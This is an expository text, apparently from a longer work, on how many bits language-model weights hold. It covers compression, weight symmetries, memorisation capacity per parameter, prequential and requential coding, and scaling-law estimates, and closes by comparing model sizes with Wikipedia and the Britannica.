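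Ordinary lossless compression can also shorten some quantised files. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, found that simple 4-bit formats had an entropy 6 to 10 times smaller than their stored size, because rounding had reduced most of the weights to a few values. Formats that rescale small groups of weights separately could shrink by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

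### Many files for one function

As with the rescaled overtime network, many files can compute the same function. Each layer of a larger network has thousands of intermediate numbers like h, called *hidden units*. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the file but not the output. A layer with n hidden units therefore has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 equivalent orderings. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) notes that these orderings all give different files as long as no two units have identical parameters.

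If the receiver needs only the function, the sender can save the bits that specify the order. For 4,096 units, Stirling's approximation gives

log₂(4096!) ≈ 4096 × (log₂ 4096 − 1.443) + 7 ≈ 43,250 bits.

Leaving out the order of the units in a layer of 4,096 saves about 5.4 kilobytes. If each unit has 4,096 incoming weights, the layer has 16.8 million weights, which take up 268 million bits in BF16, so the saving is 0.016 percent. Even if all 8 billion parameters of the smaller reference model were in such layers, the saving would be about 21 million bits out of 128 billion.

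Wider layers make the proportion even smaller, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width while log₂(n!) grows only slightly faster than the width. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) tried to use this symmetry to explain why very large networks work well on new data, but concluded that it removes too little information. The paper leaves open whether symmetries that are harder to count might remove more.

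Transformers, the design behind most language models, also have a rotational symmetry: the coordinates of some activations can be rotated if the surrounding weights are adjusted to compensate. A rotation in thousands of dimensions has millions of adjustable angles, which gives far more freedom than reordering units. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, 2024) uses this freedom for *bits-back coding*, in which the sender's choice among equivalent files carries part of the message. With two interchangeable units, for example, their order can stand for a 0 or a 1. The method reduced the size of OPT and Llama-2 models by 3 to 5 percent while preserving their accuracy.

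Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, instead searched for equivalent files that a standard compressor, Zstandard, could shorten more. On a model with 135 million parameters, reordering and rescaling units saved 14,416 bytes of a 208.5-million-byte compressed file, or 0.007 percent. Allowing small changes in behaviour saved up to 23.4 percent on a model with 360 million parameters. A saving of 23.3 percent changed test accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

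### File size and learned content

All these figures measure the size of a file under a particular code. An 8-billion-parameter file of random draws from a bell curve needs about 84 billion bits under the best code that treats each weight separately. That is almost as many as the 85 billion for a trained model, even though the random network has learned nothing. But if a pseudorandom number generator produced the draws, the file's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, because a short program containing the generator and its starting value can print the whole file.

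A model can't hold more information about its training text than its file has bits. Qwen3-8B keeps nearly the same next-token probabilities when compressed to 5.70 bits per weight, or about 46 billion bits in total. Researchers have to test the model against the training text itself to find out how much of that space holds the text.

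## How much training data the weights can memorise

A model has memorised something about a passage if having the model makes the passage shorter to write down. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to measure memorisation. It estimates that GPT-style models can store at most about 3.6 bits of information about their training data per parameter, a limit called *capacity*. An updated version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 as *How much can language models memorize?*

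### Memorisation as a shorter code

Let L(x) be the length of the shortest description of a passage x, and L(x | M) the length of the shortest description for someone who already has the model M. The saving is what M has memorised about x:

memorisation = L(x) − L(x | M).

This total mixes two things, because a model that has learned English shortens the code for every English sentence, including sentences it has never processed. To separate them, Morris and colleagues bring in a reference model R that captures the general pattern behind the data. *Unintended memorisation* is the saving that R can't supply:

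unintended memorisation = L(x | R) − L(x | R, M).

The rest of the total is *generalisation*.

Suppose an overtime payment can take 1,024 equally likely values, so recording one takes 10 bits. Someone who knows the 30-dollar rule and the hours needs no bits to record the payment of 150 dollars. A network that outputs 150 also saves 10 bits, all of it generalisation, because the rule alone saves as much. Now suppose a clerk mistakenly typed 170 in one record. The rule doesn't help predict that number, so recording it still takes 10 bits. If a larger network gives 170 a probability of one half for that record, recording it takes only 1 bit, and the 9 bits saved are unintended memorisation.

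The lengths in these definitions are Kolmogorov complexities, so Morris and colleagues can only estimate them, using the lengths that arithmetic coding would give. When both the model and the reference model are available, they use the shorter of the two codes. The estimate of memorisation therefore depends on how good the reference is. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) points out that a model can compress a passage better than the reference does because it has learned more reusable structure, without storing anything about that passage.

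### Random sequences

Random data avoid that problem. Morris and colleagues built training sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token from 2,048 equally likely ones. Each token therefore takes log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, and each sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The data contain no patterns to learn, so generalisation is zero. The ideal reference is a uniform guess, and any saving below 704 bits is information about that sequence. If a trained model encodes a sequence in 104 bits, it has memorised 600 bits of it.

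They trained small models from scratch on larger and larger sets of these sequences and added up the savings. At first the total grows with the data, because a model memorises a small set almost completely. Then the total levels off, and its value at that point is the model's capacity.

One of their models has 8 layers, activations of 256 numbers, and 6.86 million parameters. At 16-bit precision its plateau was 25.1 million bits:

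25.1 million ÷ 6.86 million ≈ 3.66 bits per parameter.

That is about 35,700 complete sequences, or 3.1 megabytes. (A caption in the paper gives this model's capacity as "23.9 MB", which agrees with the table only if "MB" means 2²⁰ bits.) The parameters take up 110 million bits, so the model stored training data equal to about 23 percent of its own size.

Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

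The capacity measurements come from models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, although the abstract mentions hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was used to test a related prediction about how well someone can tell whether a given text was in the training data.

### When the data are real text

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with FineWeb, a large collection of text from web pages. Unintended memorisation again rose with the amount of data until the models were full. It then fell as the models began to generalise, whereas with random sequences the total had stayed level. A plausible reason is that, once space is short, storing a rule of grammar helps more than storing a phone number, because the rule shortens the code for millions of sentences and the phone number shortens it for only one page.

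Capacity also limits the average amount stored per example. If the 6.86-million-parameter model were trained on ten million random sequences, it could store at most 2.5 of each sequence's 704 bits on average. A model with such a low average could still store a few often-repeated passages whole and nothing specific about the rest, but recovering those passages is a separate problem.

Models don't necessarily fill their capacity before they generalise. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on modular division, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise every answer in the training set, yet they learned the rule straight away. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising the answers and learning the rule. Memorising gets much slower as a dataset takes up more of a model's capacity.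 Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data when random answers fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. If learning the rule takes fewer passes than memorising the answers, the model generalises first and can end up memorising much less than its capacity allows.

### Two bits of factual knowledge

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked a narrower question: how many facts can a model hold? They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one attributes chosen at random, apart from a work city that follows from the employer. They then wrote the attributes up as short English biographies. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and goes on to her home town, university and job. Because chance determined the attributes, it is easy to calculate how much information each person carries:

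| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The names also add information, because identifying which one million of the 160 million possible names appear in the dataset takes about log₂ 160 = 7.3 bits per person. Including these, a million biographies hold roughly 55 million bits.

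A model's credit depends on how well it predicts the facts. If it gives the correct birth city a probability of one half, encoding the city still takes 1 bit, so the credit is 7.64 − 1 = 6.64 bits. A uniform random guess among the 200 cities gets no credit, and neither do stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", however well the model predicts them. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a model's weights must hold at least the credited number of bits, up to small terms, on average over random sets of biographies. The randomness is necessary because a designer who knew the biographies in advance could build them into the program and store nothing in the weights.

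Among GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters trained on biographies, the best stored at least 2 bits per parameter at every dataset size, and none exceeded 2.3. When the biographies contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned them almost perfectly. The shape of the network made little difference.

The amount of training mattered more. Models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, usually in new wording because every biography combined randomly chosen sentence templates in a random order. With 100 exposures, they stored only 1 bit per parameter. Other text in the training data also reduced how much they stored. When seven-eighths of the training tokens described people from a pool so large that most never appeared twice, the amount of useful knowledge stored after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker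 before the useful biographies reduced that loss to a factor of 2. Web text contains a lot of useless material that appears only once, so a model trained on it may well store much less than 2 bits of useful facts per parameter.

Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits had a negligible effect, even on models that were already full, so these models were storing facts in a quarter of the space available. Rounding to 4 bits cut the amount stored to 0.7 bits per parameter, but this was with a single rounding method. Helcig and colleagues found that newer methods preserved benchmark scores at similar precision, but their models had not been deliberately filled with random facts.

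### Why the two figures are compatible

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter includes everything a model retains about a stream of random tokens, while the figure of 2 includes only the biographical facts. To produce those facts, the model also has to store English sentence patterns and the lists of possible universities and employers, which the figure of 2 excludes. The model can therefore hold more than 2 bits per parameter in total.

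The biographies also require more flexible storage than a random sequence, which a model can reproduce by continuing it from its beginning, always in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li found that after some extra training on questions about half of the people, such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?", their models could answer most such questions about the other half. Models trained on only one fixed wording of each biography stored nearly as many bits per parameter, but earlier work by the same researchers had found that almost none of the knowledge stored this way could be used to answer questions.

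The need to learn English probably isn't the whole explanation. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) replaced sentences with triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), using one token for each entity and relation and choosing the answers at random. The smallest models they found that could recall every fact still stored only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes. Requiring perfect recall may explain some of the difference from Morris and colleagues' result, since the plateau in that experiment includes partial savings on datasets too large to memorise completely.

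Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. They find that the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with its width, the number of values in each activation. From this they suggest that language models may hold substantially more than previously estimated. Their largest dataset is a good test of that suggestion. It has 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, and each answer carries log₂ 16,640 ≈ 14 bits, for a total of about 700,000 bits. The layers of the smallest successful model have 4,617 parameters. To hold all that information, they would need to store about 152 bits per parameter, far more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold.

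The uncounted storage is in the *embedding table*, which gives every token its own row of trained numbers. With 16,643 tokens and a width of 19, the table adds about 316,000 parameters, and including them lowers the result to 2.2 bits per parameter. The table gets a new row for each new entity, so the model grows with the data even when its width hardly changes. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they too find that the number of bits per parameter levels off.

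According to one theorem, a transformer can memorise N facts with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. But there are 2^N ways to assign yes-or-no answers to N questions, so a model that can learn any of them needs a file of at least N bits. For a million questions, a thousand parameters would have to hold a thousand bits each.

### How stable the figures are

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, independently found a figure close to Morris and colleagues'. They took a model with 2.2 million parameters, already trained on ordinary text, and trained all of its weights further on random sequences. The model stored 3.95 bits per parameter, compared with the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at 32-bit precision. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences that the models had not trained on, and the apparent memorisation was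 less than 0.25 bits per sequence.

The number of bits stored per parameter depended on how long the model was trained. The same model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and the figure was still rising slowly. It also depended on which parameters were trained. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original model stays fixed, and the adapters in this study stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Adapters of almost equal size stored 3.06 or 2.03 bits per parameter depending on which part of each layer they modified.

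Changing the task can change the figure even more. Song and Ye used Morris and colleagues' approach on small transformers that read four tokens and predict a single random label, and found that they memorised only about 0.785 bits per parameter. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is therefore specific to a particular kind of network, task and training procedure.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, repeated the biography test at several precisions. At the three larger sizes, their 16-bit models stored 1.8 to 2.0 bits per parameter, not counting the parameters that convert tokens to and from activations. Models trained with 8-bit weights kept 75 to 98 percent of the 16-bit capacity. Models with about 25 million parameters kept only 9 percent of it when their weights were limited to three values.

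That last number overstates how much these models forgot. They scored much higher earlier, then lost most of that score late in training. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the drop to one item, the month of birth. The models had never learned the months, but they became extremely confident in wrong ones. In one case the correct month took about 10.4 bits to encode, while a random guess among twelve takes 3.6. The scoring formula subtracts this excess from the credit for everything else, so the measured capacity fell sharply while the models' knowledge of names, cities and universities stayed about the same.

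### Mixture-of-experts models and a trillion parameters

Many of the largest models, including Mistral Large 4, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The usual design is a *mixture of experts*, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks called experts. The other experts still take up space in the file, and evidence suggests that they hold training data too. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as many facts per parameter as these models did, counting the parameters in all the experts.

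Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found a similar pattern in larger models, with up to 8.5 billion total parameters and 1 billion active. They repeated the same training text more and more often and recorded when the models got worse at predicting new text, a sign of memorisation. They didn't measure capacity in bits. Ordinary models with 80 million parameters could train on about eight repetitions before getting worse, but mixtures with 80 million active parameters began to get worse at four. The effect tracked the total number of parameters rather than the number active.

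Looped models pass each input through the same layers several times, so they do more computation with the same parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) ran the biography test on these models, and *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that looping did not raise their capacity. Storage seems to depend much more on how many parameters a model has than on how often it uses them.

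Multiplying by the two reference sizes gives these totals:

| Parameters | At 2 bits each | At 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 billion bits | 28.8 billion bits |
| 1 trillion | 2 trillion bits | 3.6 trillion bits |

For Qwen3-8B, the totals are 35 and 63 percent of the 46 billion bits that preserve nearly all of its next-token probabilities. Such totals are already uncertain before they are converted into books or encyclopedias, as many discussions go on to do.

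Applying either figure to a trillion-parameter model is extrapolation. The largest model in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments had half a billion parameters, 2,000 times fewer, and the largest in Morris and colleagues' capacity measurements had about 20 million, 50,000 times fewer. Even the 8-billion-parameter model is 16 times larger than the first and 400 times larger than the second. Researchers still rely on the relationship at large scale. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range and estimates a model's undisclosed size from the number of obscure facts it has memorised.

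If the loss of capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in mixtures of experts is the same at the scale of Mistral Large 4, it would lower the first total for that model from 2 trillion bits to about 1.5 trillion. Facts that appeared only 100 times in the training data would lower the total further.

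## How short a description of a trained model can be

Rounding can shrink Qwen3-8B to about 46 billion bits with almost no change in its predictions. But the length of a code for rounded weights grows with the number of weights, however little the model has learned. Suppose someone trains an 8-billion-parameter network on a single sentence. A small file containing the sentence, the training program and the starting value of its random number generator would be enough to reproduce the network, yet the weights would take 32 billion bits even at 4 bits each. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point and argue that methods that compress only the weights can't reach the true limits of compression. Encoding the training run instead can give much shorter descriptions.

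### Bits for the model and bits for the data

The *description length* of a model or dataset is the number of bits that a stated code needs to specify it. The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, uses this number to choose between explanations of the same data. In the two-part version, the sender first encodes a model H in L(H) bits and then encodes the data x using that model's probabilities. The best model gives the smallest total:

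L(x) = min over H of [L(H) + log₂(1/P(x | H))].

Suppose the firm sends its overtime payments to an auditor who already has everyone's hours and the dates. Without a model, each payment takes 10 bits to send. The 15-bit network with the 30-dollar rule lowers this to an average of half a bit, which is still needed because the firm pays a higher rate on public holidays and the rule gets those payments wrong. A larger network that also handles holidays takes 65 bits to describe and lowers the average to a tenth of a bit per payment.

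| Model | Total for 1 payment | Total for 100 | Total for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 bits | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Overtime rule | 15.5 bits | 65 bits | 515 bits |
| Overtime and holidays | 65.1 bits | 75 bits | 165 bits |

The holiday network takes 50 bits more than the simple rule and saves 0.4 bits per payment, so it gives the shorter total once there are more than 125 payments.

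Real networks seem to make a similar trade. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The images also contained an easily learned colour that often matched the answer, and watermarks that predicted the answer well, but only for a network that had learned many separate patterns. As the training data grew, the networks relied on different clues, and these changes matched what the shortest two-part code predicted.

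A good code for H is hard to find when H is a large network. Writing out the weights gives a description whose length grows with the parameter count.

### Sending a model by training it

A *prequential code* (short for "predictive sequential") avoids writing out the weights. It works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program.
2. The sender encodes the first token by arithmetic coding, using the network's own probabilities.
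3. The receiver decodes the token. Both of them then train their networks on it, and if their computers do the arithmetic identically, the two networks stay identical.
4. The sender encodes the next token with the updated network, and they repeat these steps until the text ends.

The receiver now has the whole text and the trained model, even though the sender never sent any weights. In practice, training uses batches of many tokens, but the same method works.

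Early tokens take many bits because the network predicts them badly, and later ones take fewer. If successive thousands of tokens in a 5,000-token text take 10, 6, 4, 3.5 and 3.5 bits per token, the message is 27,000 bits long. The length of the message is the area under the *loss curve*, the graph of bits per token over the course of training.

Those 27,000 bits specify both the text and the model. We can estimate the model's share by subtracting the bits needed to encode the text for someone who already has the final model. At 3.5 bits per token, the text takes 17,500 bits, which leaves 9,500 for the model. On the graph, those 9,500 bits are the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at its final value.

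The subtraction relies on the *symmetry of information*, a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. Up to a small error, the shortest description of a text and a model together is as long as the shortest description of the model plus the shortest description of the text given the model. The estimate is also sensible in simple cases. If the tokens are random and the network trains on each one once, the loss never falls and the area is zero. If the text repeats one word, the loss falls almost immediately and the area is small. The area is large only if the loss keeps falling for a long time as the network learns new patterns.

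But this estimate can be too low or too high. Finzi and colleagues, in their work on epiplexity, point out that both lengths in the subtraction are only upper bounds on the shortest possible ones. In the example, suppose the shortest description of the text and model together is 26,000 bits, and the shortest description of the text given the model is 14,000. The model's true share is then 12,000 bits, not 9,500. With other numbers, the estimate could be too high.

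### Where the estimate overtakes counting parameters

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, applied this estimate to the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and have public training data and intermediate versions. They chose versions that had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the best predictions for a fixed amount of computation. For a model with N parameters, the estimate came to about

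600,000 × N^0.5 bits.

Quadrupling both the model's size and its training data therefore only doubles the estimate, while a code with a fixed number of bits per parameter becomes four times as long. Setting the formula equal to 4N, the length at 4 bits per parameter, gives a crossover at 22.5 billion parameters, below which 4N is smaller. The paper gives the crossover as about 20 billion in one place and about 30 billion in another.

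For an 8-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 54 billion bits, compared with 32 billion at 4 bits per parameter. For a trillion parameters, it gives 600 billion bits, compared with 4 trillion. The trillion-parameter figure and the model size at which the two methods give equal lengths are extrapolations, and the fitted exponent could be off by 0.1 in either direction. The formula also doesn't apply to models trained on many more tokens per parameter, as many published ones are.

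The 2025 paper presents the estimate as an upper bound on the model's Kolmogorov complexity. The epiplexity paper, by several of the same researchers, corrects this claim. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved that the same difference, which they call the *prequential regret*, bounds another description length under certain conditions. Their proof covers networks that learn to label given inputs, such as photographs.

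Imagine rerunning the training with labels drawn afresh each time, and let p(W) be the probability that it ends with the weights W. A code designed for this distribution describes W in log₂(1/p(W)) bits. If the labels Y completely determine the weights, Bayes' rule gives

log₂(1/p(W)) = log₂(1/p(Y)) − log₂(1/p(Y | W)).

The average of the first term on the right is the entropy of the labels, so it can't exceed the average length of the prequential code. If the trained network gives its training labels a probability of at least p(Y | W), then encoding the labels with the network takes no more bits than the second term. The average description length of the weights is therefore at most the average regret.

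The assumption can fail if the network fits its training labels poorly, or if its weights almost completely identify those labels. Nobody can calculate p(W) for a real training procedure, so Yang and colleagues couldn't check the assumption directly. They instead tested whether regret predicts how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. Across 540 networks trained on one standard image collection, the correlation was about 0.92. Results on a second collection were similar, except for three badly underfitted networks whose regret was negative and so couldn't bound any length. They didn't test language models, and they say large-scale pretraining may strain their assumptions. The theorem also assumes a lot about the receiver, who must already know which weights the training procedure tends to produce.

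### Requential coding

Much of a prequential message encodes details of the training text that hardly affect the model. Changing one phone number in the text would leave the trained model almost the same, but the sender still has to encode the number exactly. Qiu and colleagues introduced *requential coding*, which avoids this by having the receiver's copy of the model generate its own training text.

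It uses two models. The *student* is the model that the message describes, and the sender and receiver both have a copy. The *teacher* is usually a model of the same design that trains on real text, and only the sender has it. Each training step works like this:

1. Both copies of the student generate the same numbered list of candidate texts, using a shared random seed.
2. The sender picks a candidate in such a way that, over many steps, the chosen texts have the same distribution as texts written by the teacher.
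3. The sender transmits the candidate's number.
4. The receiver regenerates that candidate, and both copies of the student train on it.

The sender can reproduce the teacher's probabilities by picking from the student's candidates. Suppose the student gives "beans" and "roses" a probability of 1/2 each, while the teacher gives them 7/8 and 1/8. The sender goes down the list of candidates, accepts every "beans", and accepts "roses" one time in seven. Since the student produces both words equally often, the sender accepts seven "beans" for every "roses", which matches the teacher's probabilities.

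With a more efficient selection rule, the average number of bits is close to the KL divergence between the teacher and the student, the measure introduced earlier for rounded models:

7/8 × log₂((7/8)/(1/2)) + 1/8 × log₂((1/8)/(1/2)) ≈ 0.46 bits per word.

Encoding a specific word with the student's probabilities would take 1 bit. If the two models agreed completely, the sender could always pick the first candidate, and the message would need almost no bits even if the text were very unpredictable.

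For a whole batch with divergence K, Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected message length is at most

K + 2 × log₂(1 + K) + 5.21 bits.

A batch of a thousand such words has K ≈ 456, so its message takes at most 479 bits on average. Real training uses far larger batches, so the last two terms hardly matter, and the final student's description length is roughly the divergence summed over all steps.

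The length of the code depends on the choice of teacher. If the teacher is far ahead of the student, every step takes many bits to encode, but if it is barely ahead, the student learns little. Averaging the teacher over its recent versions shortened the code by removing random fluctuations that the student would otherwise have to follow. It also helped to occasionally reset the teacher to a copy of the student and retrain it briefly on real text until it was as good as before.

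### How much shorter the code gets

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on models with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The prequential code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each, so it did not compress the model. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token and was shorter than the weights stored at 4 bits each.

For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the requential code came to roughly 1 bit per parameter, a sixteenth of the size of weights stored at 16 bits each. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 1 gigabyte. The number of bits per parameter also fell as models grew, so a trillion-parameter model might need well under a trillion bits, although this is far beyond the sizes tested. One bit is much less than the 3.6 bits of training data that a parameter can hold in memorisation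 experiments, which fits the paper's view that most training runs stop far short of filling a model's capacity.

The code needed to reach a given loss even became shorter in absolute terms as the number of parameters grew by two orders of magnitude. Each training step adds to the code, and larger models need fewer steps because they learn more from each token. Averaging the predictions of up to eight models also shortened the code for a given loss, even though it multiplied the number of parameters. Part of the gain comes from extra computation, since a larger student is also better at encoding its own training text.

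A short code also guarantees something about how well a model predicts new text. There are at most 2^L models with codes of L bits. If L is small compared with the number of training tokens, any of these models is unlikely to fit the training text well by luck, so one that does fit it well should predict new text nearly as well. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the guarantees were tighter than those from an idealised 4-bit code that loses no accuracy, and they improved with model size. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its code kept getting longer and the guarantee got worse after about one pass, as one would expect if the model was starting to memorise the text.

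### A code that nobody can produce

Requential coding can describe an existing model such as Qwen3-8B only by training a student to imitate it. The code then specifies the student exactly but the original only approximately. Rounding also approximates the original, but it can start from the finished weights and doesn't need a new training run.

Producing the message is also impractically slow. The sender has to search a list of about 2^K texts to find one that suits the teacher. In one experiment, each batch had 524,288 tokens, so even a divergence of 0.01 bits per token would make K about 5,243 and give the list about 2^5243 entries. Splitting each batch into small blocks shortens the search but adds up to about 5 bits of overhead per block, which soon cancels the saving.

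The reported lengths are therefore calculated, and nobody has written out the codes themselves. Researchers take training text directly from the teacher, which has the same statistical effect as searching the list, and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. A receiver who had the message could rebuild the student in about the time it takes to train it normally.

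The shortest possible description of the model may be even shorter than the requential code. A model can forget things it learned early in training, but the code keeps the bits used to teach them, so its length can only grow during training.

### An estimate from scaling laws

It is possible to estimate a model's description length without training anything, because loss curves tend to follow a simple formula called a *scaling law*. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens,

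loss = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The constants N₀, D₀, α and β are fitted to experiments.

To find the area above the final loss, compare the loss after u tokens with the loss after all D tokens. The terms E and (N₀/N)^α are the same at both points, so they cancel:

S = ∫ from 0 to D of [(D₀/u)^β − (D₀/D)^β] du

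= D₀^β × [D^(1−β)/(1−β) − D^(1−β)]

= β/(1−β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

Finzi and colleagues use constants from a well-known set of experiments with DeepMind's Chinchilla models, β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens. For a trillion tokens, this gives

S ≈ 0.399 × 411 × 3.80 × 10⁸ ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁰ nats.

A *nat*, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits, so the estimate is 9.0 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 11 gigabytes. This estimate is sensitive to the fit. Rounding β to 0.28 while leaving the factor of 411 unchanged gives nearly 13 gigabytes, and a later reanalysis of the Chinchilla data, with β near 0.37, gives about 9 gigabytes.

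Because β is positive, the estimate grows more slowly than the data, and doubling the tokens multiplies it by only 1.64. For a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 770 billion bits. The formula fitted to the Pythia models gives 600 billion, which is reasonably close given how far both results are extrapolated.

The formula is a proxy, not a bound, for the same reason as the area it calculates, and it can be much too high. Because model size cancels out of the formula, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would also get an estimate of 11 gigabytes, although its whole file takes up only 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. In the experiments that compared the two methods directly, the area estimate was typically several times larger than the requential code, but both mostly ranked datasets in the same order.

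### Structure for an observer with limited time

These estimates come from a broader theory of what a learner can extract from data. Finzi and colleagues start with the two-part code and add a time limit. Among all programs that can calculate the probability of a dataset X within T steps, take the program P* that minimises

length of P* + average of log₂(1/P*(X)).

The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with that much computing time can usefully learn. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to that observer. Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers search over neural networks and measure the length of P* with the prequential estimate or the requential code.

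With the scaling-law constants above, a trillion tokens of text have a time-bounded entropy of about 2.7 trillion bits in the limit of abundant computation. The 90 billion bits of structure are about 3 percent of the total. The share is even smaller for images. In an experiment on 5 billion tokens each of text, chess games and small images, text had the most structure. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99 percent of it was unpredictable detail in the pixels.

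Pseudorandom numbers show why the time limit matters. Suppose a secure generator expands a secret 256-bit key into a gigabyte of digits. The output's entropy is only 256 bits, because the key determines every digit, and its Kolmogorov complexity is also tiny. But without the key, no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can distinguish the digits from coin tosses. Assuming that secure generators exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy (its apparent randomness to such an observer) is close to the full 8 billion bits, and that its epiplexity (the structure the observer can learn) is close to zero.

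Other short computations produce structure. The researchers tested this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on itself and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells 48 steps later. Under one rule, the models soon predicted the result perfectly and had little to learn. Under a second, they made no progress, as with pseudorandom numbers. Under a third, rule 54, they kept improving and learned a lot, although all three rules are equally short.

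More computing time can make that structure unnecessary. In a related test with rule 54, models with little compute did best by predicting the final row directly, which probably required them to learn how the larger patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of compute, models did better by working through the intermediate rows, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, apparently because they had found the short solution of applying the rule repeatedly.

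### AlphaZero and the unreadable recipe

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes and the learning algorithm is also short, but the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. If the random seed is fixed, the rules and the algorithm determine all of those parameters, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. The data-processing inequality likewise implies that self-play adds no information about the outside world.

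Yet the network contains knowledge that a person with only the rules lacks, such as openings, tactics and ways to judge which positions are strong. All of it follows from the rules, but AlphaZero took thousands of hours on specialised processors to extract it. An even shorter program could play perfect chess without this knowledge by searching every possible continuation, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board, so a player with limited time needs the knowledge. In this sense, computation can create structure for an observer with limited computing time, even when it creates no information as Shannon or Kolmogorov defined it.

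The shortest description of a model also need not make the model readable. A programmer could read AlphaZero's rules and learning algorithm in an afternoon and understand every line, but still not know why the trained network prefers one move to another. To find out what the algorithm produces, the programmer would have to run it, which would yield the same unreadable weights.

A requential message is no easier to read. It is a long list of candidate numbers, and a reader can interpret each one only with an exact copy of the student at that point in its training. Even for the overtime network, a recipe might consist of a random seed, a training program and payroll records. It would specify all three weights exactly without containing an explicit statement that the firm pays 30 dollars an hour.

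## Model sizes compared with text collections and human reading

Few people can picture 28.8 billion bits, so writers usually compare model sizes with encyclopedias and libraries. These comparisons are often off by a factor of eight or more, partly because people disagree about how big a library is, and partly because uncompressed text takes up much more space than the same text compressed.

### How big the collections are

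The conversions below assume six characters per word (five letters and a space or punctuation mark) and one byte per character. Wikipedia's page about its own size assumes the same word length and counts 5,125,583,368 words in English articles on 1 March 2026, or about 717 per article. That comes to 31 billion characters, or 31 gigabytes of plain text. *enwiki*, a copy on Hugging Face meant for use with language models, is somewhat larger, at 35.5 gigabytes. According to the *Dataset Card for Enwiki Dataset*, the copy adds formatting marks and fills in the templates that articles share.

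The last mass-produced printing of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, from 2010, has 32 volumes and more than 44 million words, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest encyclopedia*. English Wikipedia is about 116 times longer.

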